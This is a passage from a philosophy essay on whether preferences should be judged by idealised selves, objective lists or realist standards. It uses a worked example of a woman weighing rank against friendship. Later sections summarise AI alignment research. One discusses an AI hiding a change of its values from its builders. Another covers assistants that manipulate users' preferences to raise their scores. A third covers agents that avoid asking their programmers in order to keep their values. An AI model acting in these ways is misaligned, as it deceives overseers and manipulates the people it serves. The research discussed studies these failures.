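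The same article expresses the hope that people with different values could agree on a method, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to run an experiment. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the scientists trust experiments on the grounds that electrons have a mass whatever anyone believes. Subjectivists have no such fact to check a method against, which is why Carlsmith's problem arises.

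In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes, in which people bargain over the future and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as the others' preferred future would be good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than no future at all. The 1% could therefore demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wouldn't reliably notice this problem, possibly including himself, isn't clever enough to carry out the proposal. He added that ordinary humans probably shouldn't attempt it, even with a long time to think.

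### What reflection might remove

Yudkowsky's proposal relies on people wanting to become kinder as they reflect. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we shouldn't expect the same of every mind, because an agent uses its present preferences to decide which ones to keep. Even after reflection, for example, humans would rather love a few children than spend their lives at fertility clinics to spread as many of their genes as possible.

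Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is curiosity. An impulse to explore is useful to a mind that can't calculate which information is worth having. Once an AI can make that calculation, it may find the impulse clumsy and remove it. Humans tend to keep their curiosity because they value it for its own sake, but an AI might not. They think kindness could disappear in a similar way. Even if training gave an AI some kindness, reflection might remove it rather than strengthen it.

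The argument is about AI and describes a possible mechanism, not an observed result. But it is also relevant to evolved preferences, because in Rayo and Robson's model some tastes substitute for information that an animal lacks. If Mara's kindness began as a rough guide to finding allies, she would no longer need that guide once she could predict everyone's behaviour. Whether she stayed kind would depend on whether she also wanted to be kind for its own sake. An adviser who expects full information to make her kinder should ask which of her present wants would keep her kind once kindness had stopped being useful.

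### Hoping that the procedures converge

The choice of procedure would matter little if every reasonable one gave the same result. In a discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant quotes Soares's remark that it shouldn't matter who does the job, because the outcome shouldn't depend on the path taken. Another participant had called this claim "literally false".

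Soares can hold this view and still expect an AI to end up with alien values, if he thinks humans start out similar enough to converge. But the table of Mara's reflections shows that similar starting points aren't enough. Convergence depends on whether reflection makes differences larger or smaller. Suppose each round of reflection moved her weight on rank halfway towards 0.4. After five rounds, her office weight of 0.6 and her home weight of 0.3 would both be about 0.4, and she would accept the treatment in either frame of mind.

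Even convergence wouldn't prove that the result was right. People who entered the desire machine would probably agree that entering was a good idea. Carlsmith worries that, however careful he was, some idea might take over every version of him on the way to full information. All of them would then agree, but he might still have reason to call the idea a trap.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay argues that only people whose values are still unsettled have nothing to lose by deferring to reflection. If Mara is already sure that she wants to look after her mother, she would lose something she cares about now if a procedure changed her mind. This answers a possible argument for deferring anyway, which is that Mara will gain if the procedures converge, and if they don't, no answer is better than another.

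### Accepting a partly open answer

Carlsmith also suggests tolerating some disagreement among the procedures. We can call some people bald without knowing exactly how much hair a person must lose to count as bald. Similarly, idealised selves who disagree about a lot may still agree on some things. For example, it would be a mistake for Carlsmith to devote his life to eating bricks, because hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to.

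Mara can use this too. Suppose the plausible procedures would give her weights on rank anywhere from 0.25 to 0.65. The treatment is worth having only if the weight is below about 0.45, so different procedures lead to different conclusions about it. But every weight in that range rules out the drug that would make her more ambitious and leave her with rank 9 and friendship 1, because she would prefer that life to her present one only if her weight on rank were above two-thirds. An adviser can therefore tell her to avoid that drug without knowing which procedure is best.

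This seems to be the strongest reply to Carlsmith's objections, because it allows for error without requiring a single correct procedure. But it depends on which procedures count as plausible. If we include every procedure that people would approve of after going through it, brainwashing qualifies and the agreement disappears. We have to use values we already hold to exclude some procedures, and people with very different values might exclude different ones.

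### Taking small steps

Another of Carlsmith's readers proposes building up an idealised self through small changes, each of which the previous self approves. Mara might begin with enough sleep and a month without deadlines. The rested Mara could then decide whether to travel, study or talk to former patients. She is more likely to choose well than the tired Mara, and neither has to imagine a mind vastly larger than her own.

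The reader who suggested this admits that it soon becomes less useful. After the obvious problems are gone, Mara still has to decide which kinds of idealisation are best. Even an early step may favour one side of her, since a month away from the office might also separate her from the people who admire her work. As in the example of Gandhi's pills, someone can approve every step and still reach a result they would have rejected at the start.

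Small steps work best when each one improves Mara's judgement in a way she can check. If she sleeps better and makes fewer mistakes at work, she has some evidence that her judgement has improved. If the only evidence is that she now cares less about rank, she has to use her values to decide whether that was an improvement.

### Making the choice

Carlsmith concludes that the person has to choose. Suppose someone decides to do whatever they would do with full information, and then they get it. Their rule is now to do whatever a fully informed person in their situation would do. But they are that person, and they haven't decided yet. At some point they have to stop predicting their choice and make it.

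Yudkowsky similarly warns that the result of his procedure would have no moral authority, and that people should work out their own philosophies. If they always asked their extrapolated selves, those selves might never have learned another way to find answers.

A friend of Carlsmith's was upset that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. That he would become cruel under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to. Idealised selves can still be useful advisers. Carlsmith often imagines a ghostly version of himself with unlimited time and patience, who can visit anyone's life but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost partly because he can understand it, and trusts it less as he imagines it becoming stranger.

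The worry is that a choice with no standard behind it would be arbitrary. Carlsmith doesn't have a complete answer, but he points out that the chooser isn't indifferent, as someone picking between two identical tins of soup would be. The worry remains, since the brainwashed paperclip lover isn't indifferent either. His conclusion is more convincing when Mara's plausible procedures disagree than when they agree. If they all reject the more ambitious life, she would need a better reason for ignoring them than "I choose to".

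On the original treatment, Mara is free to decide how much rank will matter to her. She can commit herself to her friends, or to her work, and use that commitment to settle later conflicts. The commitment would then help determine whether her weight on rank is 0.2 or 0.6, so she can't justify it by saying that it matches the weight she already had. Her sister may think that Mara could sincerely choose rank, after full reflection, and still be choosing the worse life. To defend that view, her sister would need a standard that doesn't come from any version of Mara.

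## Appealing to a standard outside the agent's preferences

Mara's sister can be right only if a preference can be mistaken in roughly the way a belief can. If Mara believes the last bus leaves at ten but it leaves at nine, she is wrong, however well the belief fits with everything else she thinks. Her sister has to explain what a preference for rank could be wrong about.

### Desires that fit their objects

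*The Desire Machine* ends with a proposal of this kind. Forrester argues that a desire represents its object as good, so it is more fitting the more its object is worth wanting. Similarly, fear fits its object if the object could harm you, admiration fits if the object is admirable, and a belief fits if it is true.

On the plain desire theory, as Heathwood defines it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what you want is good for you in itself, and most supporters would add that the benefit is greater the more you want it. Forrester also weights each satisfied desire's contribution to well-being by how fitting the desire is. Users of the desire machine do badly on this account because so many of their satisfied desires, such as wanting injustices to happen, are unfitting.

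He gives no formula, but a natural one for Mara multiplies the strength of each desire by how far she satisfies it and by how fitting it is. Let r be how fitting it is for her to want rank and f how fitting it is for her to want friendship, each between 0 and 1. Her two lives then score

without treatment: 0.6 × 8 × r + 0.4 × 3 × f = 4.8r + 1.2f

with treatment: 0.2 × 2 × r + 0.8 × 8 × f = 0.4r + 6.4f.

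The treated life scores higher unless r is at least 1.18 times f. If her sister sets r at 0.5 and f at 0.9, the untreated life scores about 3.5 and the treated life about 6.0. If both desires are perfectly fitting, the untreated life scores 6.0 and the treated life 6.8, which are the numbers Bykvist would compare.

This version of the account also keeps a weakness of Bykvist's rule. After the surgery that makes her want only rank, Mara's score is 8r, or 4.0 with her sister's figures, which is higher than the 3.5 for her present life. She has lost the worthier of her two desires, but the sum counts only desires she has, so losing one lowers her score only by the satisfaction it was giving her. Forrester could add that lacking a fitting desire is bad for a person, but his account doesn't include this.

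The account departs only partly from subjectivism, because what is fitting to want can depend on who wants it. It is fitting for a dog, but not its owner, to want dog food. Mara's sister therefore has to argue that friendship is worth more than rank for someone like Mara, and she still needs a way to find r and f.

### Lists of what is good for people

One way to fill in those numbers is to draw up a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of view an objective list theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His examples of good things included knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things included being deceived and losing one's liberty.

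Nearly every such list includes friendship, though hardly any include rank. The lists often include achievement too, and Mara's ambition may help her achieve more. Suppose her sister's list contains only friendship and achievement, and that Mara's achievement would be 7 without the treatment and 3 with it. If the two count equally, her present life scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.0 and the treated life scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, so she should accept it. If achievement counts for 0.6 and friendship for 0.4, her present life scores 5.4 and the treated life 5.0, so she should refuse.

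These sums don't include Mara's own weights, so the verdict is the same before and after the treatment. The surgeon can't raise her score by making her want only rank. But someone might have everything on the list and be bored by all of it, and it seems odd to call that life good for them. Parfit considered a mixed view that requires a person both to have the good things and to want them. The fitting-desire account is similar, since a good thing that nobody wants adds nothing to the sum.

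A list also needs some authority. If it only records what Mara's sister cares about, Mara has no reason to prefer it to her own weights.

### The man who doesn't mind future Tuesdays

Realists about value think such a list could be correct in a stronger sense. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires, approval and judgements about what is good. A subjectivist can agree that Mara is wrong to value rank if that value wouldn't survive being weighed against her others, but realists think she could be wrong even if it did survive.

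By this definition, Railton's theory of a person's good is not realist. Suppose a long life is good for Ann because her fully informed self would want her to want one. If Ann's attitudes changed so much that her informed self no longer wanted this, a long life would stop being good for her, whereas a realist can say it would still be good.

Parfit's best-known example in favour of realism is a man who cares about pain and pleasure in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be just as bad on a Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday comes, he will mind it as much as anyone would.

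His preference seems mistaken, but it is hard to explain why using standards based on his present attitudes. He has no false belief that better information could correct. His indifference can also be consistent with everything else he wants before Tuesday, so reflection might not change it.

Subjectivists can point out that the man will object on Tuesday. Suppose the Tuesday operation causes 10 units of pain and the Wednesday one 2. If we average his selves as Pettigrew does, giving the earlier self a weight of v, the Tuesday operation scores −10(1 − v) and the Wednesday one −2. He should choose Wednesday unless v is above 0.8. This gives the right answer for most weights, but most people think choosing Tuesday is a mistake whatever v is.

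In a 2009 paper on what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, Street argues that if the man's attitudes were fully coherent, he would be strange but not mistaken. Someone who can't accept this has a reason to be a realist. But realism alone doesn't favour friendship over rank. It implies only that there can be an answer that Mara's attitudes don't determine, and her sister still has to show what that answer is.

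### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street thinks that what we know about evolution counts against there being any such answer. Her argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist has to say either that this influence is unrelated to the independent truths about value or that it is related to them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our values are probably wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
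4. If it is related, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths, but there is a better scientific explanation of why we have these values.
5. So realism doesn't fit with what we know about where our values came from.

To support the claim about selection, she points out that people in very different cultures think they have reason to stay alive, to do more for their own children than for strangers, and to return favours. They could have believed the opposite, but creatures that acted on such beliefs would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to helping those who have helped them.

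The influence is indirect, because our ancestors probably inherited an unreflective pull towards returning favours, not the belief that they ought to, and this pull later shaped people's beliefs. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel strongly that they should kill offspring that weren't theirs, and human morality would probably look very different. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculative and says her conclusion depends on their being roughly right. Her conclusion depends only on the broad pattern, so it wouldn't matter if Mara had picked up her wish for rank at school.

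If selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, as a realist might say, evolved values could match that truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. If selection pushed people towards one of two opposite answers on each of six basic values, and each answer independently had an even chance of being right, the chance of getting all six right would be 1 in 64. It would be far smaller if each question had many possible answers.

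A realist might reply that people have spent thousands of years using reflection to correct their values against an independent standard. Street answers that people can judge a value only by relying on other values. If selection distorted nearly all of them, people have been using distorted values to correct other distorted values.

The realist can instead say that selection favoured true values because it helps to know what one has reason to do. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, that selection favoured values because they led to advantageous behaviour. The feeling that a favour calls for a favour in return leads people to help those who help them, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This helping had advantages whether or not the feeling was true.

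She gives three reasons to prefer the simpler hypothesis. First, it doesn't need independent truths about value. Second, it is clearer, because we can see why an animal would benefit from noticing a fire, but not why it would benefit from noticing a truth that can't physically harm it. Third, it explains more. For example, people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many now think is wrong. This tendency may have benefited our ancestors by directing their help to relatives and to people likely to return it. A realist who thinks the tendency is mistaken can't explain it by saying that our ancestors recognised a truth.

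Some realists identify goodness with a natural fact, such as whatever helps people flourish, and animals may well have benefited from tracking facts like that. Street replies that we have to use our evolved values to decide which natural fact goodness is, so the same question comes up again.

### How realists reply

People can do astrophysics even though natural selection never favoured astrophysicists, so perhaps they can also recognise independent values as a by-product of some other ability. Street answers that astrophysics extends simpler abilities to understand nearby objects, which helped our ancestors. If our ability to recognise values also extends a simpler ability, the realist has to explain how the simpler one evolved. Otherwise, our ability to recognise values would be a remarkable accident, like the human eye arising as a side effect of something unrelated.

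Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer concede much more. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, explains that they accept that evolutionary explanations debunk most moral beliefs, but try to save the principle that everyone's well-being counts equally. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured this belief, because people who act on it will sometimes sacrifice their most vital interests for strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we grasp it by reason, as we grasp mathematical truths.

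The philosopher Guy Kahane objects that the principle gives no guidance until we know what well-being is, and that our beliefs about well-being evolved too. We probably think pleasure is good because seeking it helped our ancestors survive. Some beliefs about well-being don't seem to be products of selection, such as the belief that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation. If that makes a belief more trustworthy, we should trust the ascetic's view of well-being over nearly everyone else's.

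Jaquet suggests combining realism about morality with subjectivism about well-being. Pleasure is then good for people because they like it, even though selection explains why they like it. On this view, the well-being of Mara's colleagues counts as much as her own, regardless of what she wants, which may give her a moral reason to stop undermining them. But whether the treatment would be good for Mara herself depends on her attitudes, so we still have to choose between her weights.

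The boldest reply is in Enoch's *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). Enoch thinks realists must explain why our beliefs about value match the independent truths, and he proposes a pre-established harmony, in which a third factor explains both. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that valued what helped them survive, so they came to value things that were good. The match would then not be luck, even though the creatures didn't have to detect any truths about value.

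This explanation assumes that survival is good, which is one of the evolved beliefs in question. *Moral lottery* (2011) quotes Street's answer, which compares the realist to someone who insists they have won the New York lottery without any independent reason to think so. If a hundred groups of creatures each had different but perfectly coherent values, and only one group's values matched the independent truth, every group could assume one of its own values and use it to explain why its others are reliable, but ninety-nine of them would be wrong.

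A realist can object that this asks too much. Nobody can show that their senses are reliable without using them, yet few people conclude that they should stop trusting their senses. But we can at least use our senses to explain why seeing a predator accurately would help an animal, without assuming anything about value. Enoch's reply shows that someone who already trusts evolved values can consistently be a realist, but it gives much less help to someone who has begun to doubt those values.

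It wouldn't help Mara much in any case. If survival is good, people may be roughly right to value food and safety. But one person gains rank only when others lose it, so a wish for rank could have helped some ancestors without doing any good overall.

Realists often appeal to pain, because its badness seems not to depend on anyone's values. Street asks whether a sensation still counts as pain if the person having it doesn't mind it. If it does, then a patient who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation is still in pain, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it. If it doesn't, then pain is bad at least partly because people mind it. This is a good answer about pain someone feels now, but it doesn't settle what Parfit's man should do on Monday, because everyone agrees that he will mind the pain on Tuesday.

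Even if realism is true, Mara might still have to decide what to do. Timothy Williamson's book *Good as Usual* (2025) defends the view that we know many truths about what is good and right that don't depend on our minds. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) argues that knowing what we ought to do, understood as a fact, doesn't settle what to do. Mara could accept her sister's proof that friendship is better than rank and still wonder whether to call the clinic. Many realists would call her confused, because they think knowing that she ought to call already answers her question.

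### Whether subjectivists escape

Street thinks her argument does not threaten subjectivism, because subjectivism explains value by our attitudes rather than the other way around. Creatures that valued certain things survived, and those things became valuable because the creatures valued them. Selection shaped our attitudes toward breaking a bone, and those attitudes make it bad for us, so it is no coincidence that we evolved to think it is bad. On this view, selection could not have given us the wrong basic values, because there is no standard independent of our attitudes that they could fail to meet.

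If people had evolved like lions and, after reflection, still approved of males killing other males' offspring, a subjectivist would have to say that those males had reason to do it. Street accepts conclusions of this sort. A reader who can't accept them may prefer realism, even though it is difficult for realists to explain how we know what is good.

The view that value depends on our attitudes does not fully escape the problem of evolutionary distortion. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that this view is a claim about what value is, and its truth is not supposed to depend on our attitudes. Evolution may have distorted our judgement about that claim too.

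They also show how facts about a value's origins can count against it even if subjectivism is true. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if they were fully informed and had reached reflective equilibrium, because they would learn certain facts about how it evolved. If what is right for them depends on what they would then believe, those facts are evidence that their current belief is wrong. So a subjectivist can ignore the origins of a value only if learning about them wouldn't change what the person wants.

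### When an origin counts against a value

Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce to explain how a belief's origin can undermine it. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. You would need other evidence to decide whether baobabs are native to Australia.

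Now suppose the pill had made you want to see a baobab. You might resent whoever gave it to you, but you could still enjoy the trip. A desire doesn't need evidence in the way a belief does, unless it represents its object as good. On the fitting-desire account, desires do represent their objects as good. This gives Mara a way to criticise her wish for rank, but it also exposes all her other desires to debunking.

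This matters because friendship probably has an evolutionary explanation too. If learning about evolution leads Mara to halve both r and f, all the scores halve and the treated life still has the highest score, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of r to f. A debunking argument can help her choose only if it applies more strongly to one desire than to the other.

Many published arguments are selective in this way. Dale and Saad list attempts to debunk egoism, the desire for retribution, and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Anyone using such an argument should check whether the same explanation would also undermine the values they want to keep, as Kahane did for the value of pleasure.

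A value's origin therefore counts against it when the person holds it partly because they think it reflects some fact, the process that produced it would have done so whatever the fact was, and they have no support for it from outside that process. Suppose Mara thinks the strength of her wish for rank shows that rank must matter. If she learns that selection would have made the wish strong whether or not rank matters, she should stop relying on its strength. She may still value rank because of what it lets her build, and the evolutionary explanation doesn't undermine that reason.

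Favouring one's own group is a clearer case. Many people can give little reason why outsiders should count for less, beyond a strong feeling that they do. Evolution explains that feeling, and most people also hold values that oppose it, such as fairness. Without those values, the evolutionary explanation would take away a reason to favour their group but give them no reason to treat outsiders equally.

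### Artificial agents that accept debunking arguments

Dale and Saad mainly ask what happens if an AI system with human values encounters arguments that those values are unreliable. If its builders gave it good values but never exposed it to such debunking arguments in training, it might read one after release, accept it and change what it wants. Deleting these arguments from its training data probably wouldn't work, because a capable system could find them later or reconstruct them. It might even treat the deletion as evidence that the arguments were good.

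Training the system to respond to some debunking arguments has its own dangers:

- It might respond to too many. Having learned to give up favouritism towards its own group, it might also give up reasonable beliefs about the importance of friends and family.
- It might hide a change of values until after its release, if it expected its builders to stop the release otherwise.
- It might seek out arguments that would lead it to values it could satisfy more easily, which would be a slow version of the desire machine.
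- It might apply the same reasoning to its own training, and reject human values because humans had instilled them.

Dale and Saad conclude that such AI systems should err toward changing their values too little rather than too much, as long as people can correct them. A safe AI could become dangerous if it responds badly to debunking arguments, though responding well isn't enough to make an AI safe. They compare humanity to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from most mistakes but not from adopting a goal that destroys that future.

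One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that persuades one member to do something terrible may not persuade the others. In an example test, researchers would set up three copies of GPT-4, one as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. They would then give all three invented evidence debunking the belief that early death is bad, and see whether they would all vote to kill someone for a slightly larger budget.

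This is a proposal, not a report of an experiment. Copies of one model might share a weakness that their assigned outlooks don't remove. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the scheme suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which rules out driving on a motorway. Their preference for changing too little also makes sense only if the starting values are tolerable. If an AI began with the values of a slave-owning society, keeping them could itself be disastrous.

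The same asymmetry gives Mara a reason to be careful. If the treatment is permanent and she can have it next year instead, refusing it now is the easier mistake to correct. The argument is weaker if the drug wears off after three months, or if her friends are about to give up on her.

### Acting for a value one doesn't yet grasp

So far, Mara's sister has tried to show that friendship is worth more than Mara thinks. Mara may not yet be able to see this, but she may still suspect that it is true. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes how someone can act on such a suspicion.

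One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to value classical music. The student doesn't enjoy it much yet, and may have to promise herself a treat for staying awake through a symphony. But if someone offered her the treat without the symphony, she would feel that they had missed the point. She thinks there is something in the music that she can't hear yet, and she regards her present reasons for listening as inadequate substitutes for the reasons she hopes to have later.

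Callard calls this aspiration, and contrasts it with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value they think they already understand. Mara's pursuit of promotion is ambition. She would be aspiring if she started going to her friends' Friday dinners because she suspected that friendship offers more than she has noticed. She might go at first because the food is good, while knowing that this isn't really why she is there.

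The present-preference rule leaves most of this out. It could count Mara's wish to appreciate friendship among her current preferences, but she thinks she understands friendship's value too poorly to say how much that wish should count. Under the later-preference rule, her future approval would settle the matter however she came to have it. Callard thinks the later self can justify the earlier one's efforts, but she describes a long process of learning through the person's own effort. She also disagrees that changes like becoming a parent are single decisions made in ignorance, since people usually start to learn what parents value well before they have a child.

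A subjectivist could say that the student is finding out what she would like if she knew more, as Sobel's ice-cream taster does. This explanation works for a student who only needs to hear more music, but it works less well if the classes also change what she can care about, because there may have been no settled fact about what she would like. It is then more natural to say that she is learning to recognise something good, which fits realism or the fitting-desire account better.

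But people can also aspire to things that aren't worth valuing. A new member of a cult may feel bored by the leader's speeches, blame himself, and work hard until he finds them profound. His progress might feel just like the music student's. Callard's account explains how a person can reasonably pursue a value before they grasp it, but not which values deserve the effort.

It helps if learners can still discover that they were wrong. The music student learns to tell a good performance from a bad one, and after a year she might decide that a composer everyone admires is dull. The cult member, by contrast, has to treat his doubts as his own failure. Mara could go to the dinners for a year and still find them tedious, which would be evidence that her sister had overrated them, or at least that they didn't suit her.

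## Changing someone else's values

So far Mara has been deciding about her own treatment. Suppose instead that an AI assistant is instructed to satisfy her preferences, and that it can change those preferences as well as her circumstances. With a year of introductions and reminders, it could raise her friendship score from 3 to 5 and leave her rank at 8. By her present weights, that life scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. Or it could talk her into wanting only rank, which would have the same effect as the surgery and raise the score of her existing life to 8.0. If the assistant uses the preferences she ends up with, it gets a higher score by changing what she wants than by improving her friendships.

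In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly.

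In Carroll and colleagues' model, each action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each step. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have. "Satisfy their preferences" is then an incomplete instruction, because someone still has to specify which preferences.

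Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, ten showings in a row total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 when each is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, and −1,000 when all are scored by his original preferences. The researchers argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to the first method, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

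Scoring everything by the original preferences protects Bob, but only because he started out disliking conspiracies. If he had started as a believer, the system would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The same thing could happen to Mara. Without interference, her weight on rank might drift down to 0.4, and she would then prefer the treated life. An assistant that scores outcomes by her original weights would have a reason to prevent that drift, perhaps by filling her evenings with work.

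Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Each either favours some influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many settings. This doesn't prove that no better rule exists. They also point out that the same scores can describe influence that seems desirable. Bob's scores would also fit a pupil who hates his first mathematics lesson and loves the rest, so the scores alone can't distinguish the teacher from the conspiracy feed.

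### Learning values without steering them

Mara's assistant might start out unsure what she wants and have to ask her. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies how such an agent could manipulate what it learns. Armstrong's deliberately absurd example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should make cakes or cause deaths. It gives each answer a probability of one half, and it can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first.

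If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its present mixed values. If it asks, it will hear "cake" or "death" with equal probability and act on the answer. By its present values, it scores one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, for an average of 1.0, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is to judge what it would do after hearing the answer by values it already suspects are wrong. If it scores each outcome by the values it would hold after hearing the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0, and it asks.

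That repair fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows the programmers will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1.0 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. Armstrong therefore adds a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each set of values later must equal the probability it gives that set now. An agent that is certain it will hear "cake" must already believe cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition also has to hold given any further fact, or the agent could still avoid hearing a remark such as "the right option is whichever one is harder".

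Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, so he also describes a simpler one that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, its score becomes

v − (the v it expected if the change happened) + (the u it expected if the change didn't happen).

Suppose Mara's assistant expects to score 6.0 by serving her as she is and 8.0 by serving her once she wants only rank. If it changes her values, its expected score is 8.0 − 8.0 + 6.0 = 6.0, so it has no reason to persuade her.

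But the agent has no reason to protect her either. If an efficient way of working happened to make her gradually lose interest in her friends, the agent wouldn't count that as a loss. It would also give up anything she was going to value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong says that getting an agent to arrive at values that are good for people is a separate and much bigger problem.

Training methods also rely on assumptions about how people express what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system infers a reward function from their choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers influencing people so that their comparisons fit the model the method assumes. If this changes only how people answer, it may be as harmless as explaining a questionnaire. But a system that benefits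 from a good fit could also achieve it by changing what people want, and it may be hard to tell from the answers alone which has happened.

### Taking the target from evolution

Another approach is to define people's values by something an assistant can't easily change. Roger Dearnaley proposes this in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, where he imagines AI systems that already want to serve people and ask what "human values" means so that they can research the details. He would tell them that human values are the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes humans prefer, and would refer them to evolutionary psychology. These adaptations include what individuals want for themselves, such as all the money in the town's banks, and the compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to someone else.

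Dearnaley offers this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which he finds too loosely defined to bet humanity's survival on. He argues that his proposal rests on an existing science that makes testable predictions and explains why people want things and when their wants are likely to misfire. He adds that it doesn't require anyone to settle the long disputes of moral philosophy first. He admits that much of the field consists of plausible but untested stories, and that AI systems would have to come close to completing it.

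He also expects evolved values to rank only some outcomes. Killing everyone is clearly bad by those values, but different societies could balance individual rights against group cohesion in different ways and still be consistent with them. An assistant probably couldn't use them to decide whether Mara's weight on rank should be 0.6 or 0.2. If she picked up her ambition at school, the definition may not cover it, although it matters as much to her wherever it came from.

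A commenter on the proposal objects that human values conflict, so they can't simply be what is good, and that they include a drive for power and dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI. Dearnaley replies that he means the values nearly everyone shares, and that an aligned AI would protect human lives without wanting to preserve its own. This answers the worry that an AI would copy the drive for power, since an assistant can learn that Mara wants rank without wanting any for itself. It doesn't resolve the conflict when Mara and a colleague want the same promotion.

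The commenter adds that evolved morality favours one's own tribe, and that concern for everybody is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley answers that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. That is good advice, but it comes from reasoning about what tribalism would lead to now. If the AI systems should follow this reasoning when it conflicts with an evolved instinct, then the instinct doesn't define the target.

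Dearnaley similarly concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle questions of mismatch. He expects the AI systems to ask what they should do about people who love sugar and fat and then get diabetes and heart disease. The systems could respect these tastes, follow the tastes people would have if they had evolved for the modern world, or develop better appetite drugs. He would have the systems discuss with people what they would want if they met the conditions of coherent extrapolated volition, such as knowing more, and "also were more evolved", though he would limit this last change. When another commenter says that his proposal continues coherent extrapolated volition rather than replacing it, he largely agrees.

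The added condition could do harm. People who had evolved for modern conditions would have tastes that helped them leave descendants. They might be indifferent to cake, but they might also dislike contraception. If ambitious people still have more surviving children, a more evolved Mara would want rank even more than she does now. Knowing more can correct what she would recognise as a mistake, but being more evolved might just replace her preferences with ones that help her leave more descendants.

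### When the biology can change too

A definition based on biology stays fixed only as long as the biology does. In an earlier essay, Dearnaley asks what happens when an AI whose goal is to serve human values can change those values. The usual argument that an agent will protect its goal doesn't help here, because the AI could make people easier to please without changing its own goal. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to wear the latest fashions can keep that goal while the fashions change, and could even influence them.

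He thinks upbringing and culture give it some room to do this, and that genetic engineering and brain implants would eventually remove nearly every limit. Fixing the target at the values people held just before such systems existed would create a different problem, because those people would have had no considered views about most of what came later, and their descendants could never overrule them. But if the target moves with each generation, the steps may each look reasonable to the people taking them and still eventually lead to beings whose values nobody alive today would recognise.

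The first of two difficult examples is psychopathy. Dearnaley assumes that it affects 2–4% of people and is mostly genetic, though he doesn't claim to know that it's genetic. Most people would like a world without psychopaths, but he suggests that psychopaths would rather keep living among people they can exploit. If an AI followed the majority and edited the genes responsible out of later generations, it would also remove the people who objected, and the values it served would then support what it had done. He predicts this would happen and says he uneasily agrees with it.

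Dearnaley's second example is war. He thinks humans have an evolved ability to stop seeing their enemies as human, which makes it easier to kill them. A group that lost this ability might be defeated by one that kept it, so he imagines an edit that lets the ability work only against people who have dehumanised others first. If everyone had this edit, nothing would trigger the ability except a serious misunderstanding or successful disinformation.

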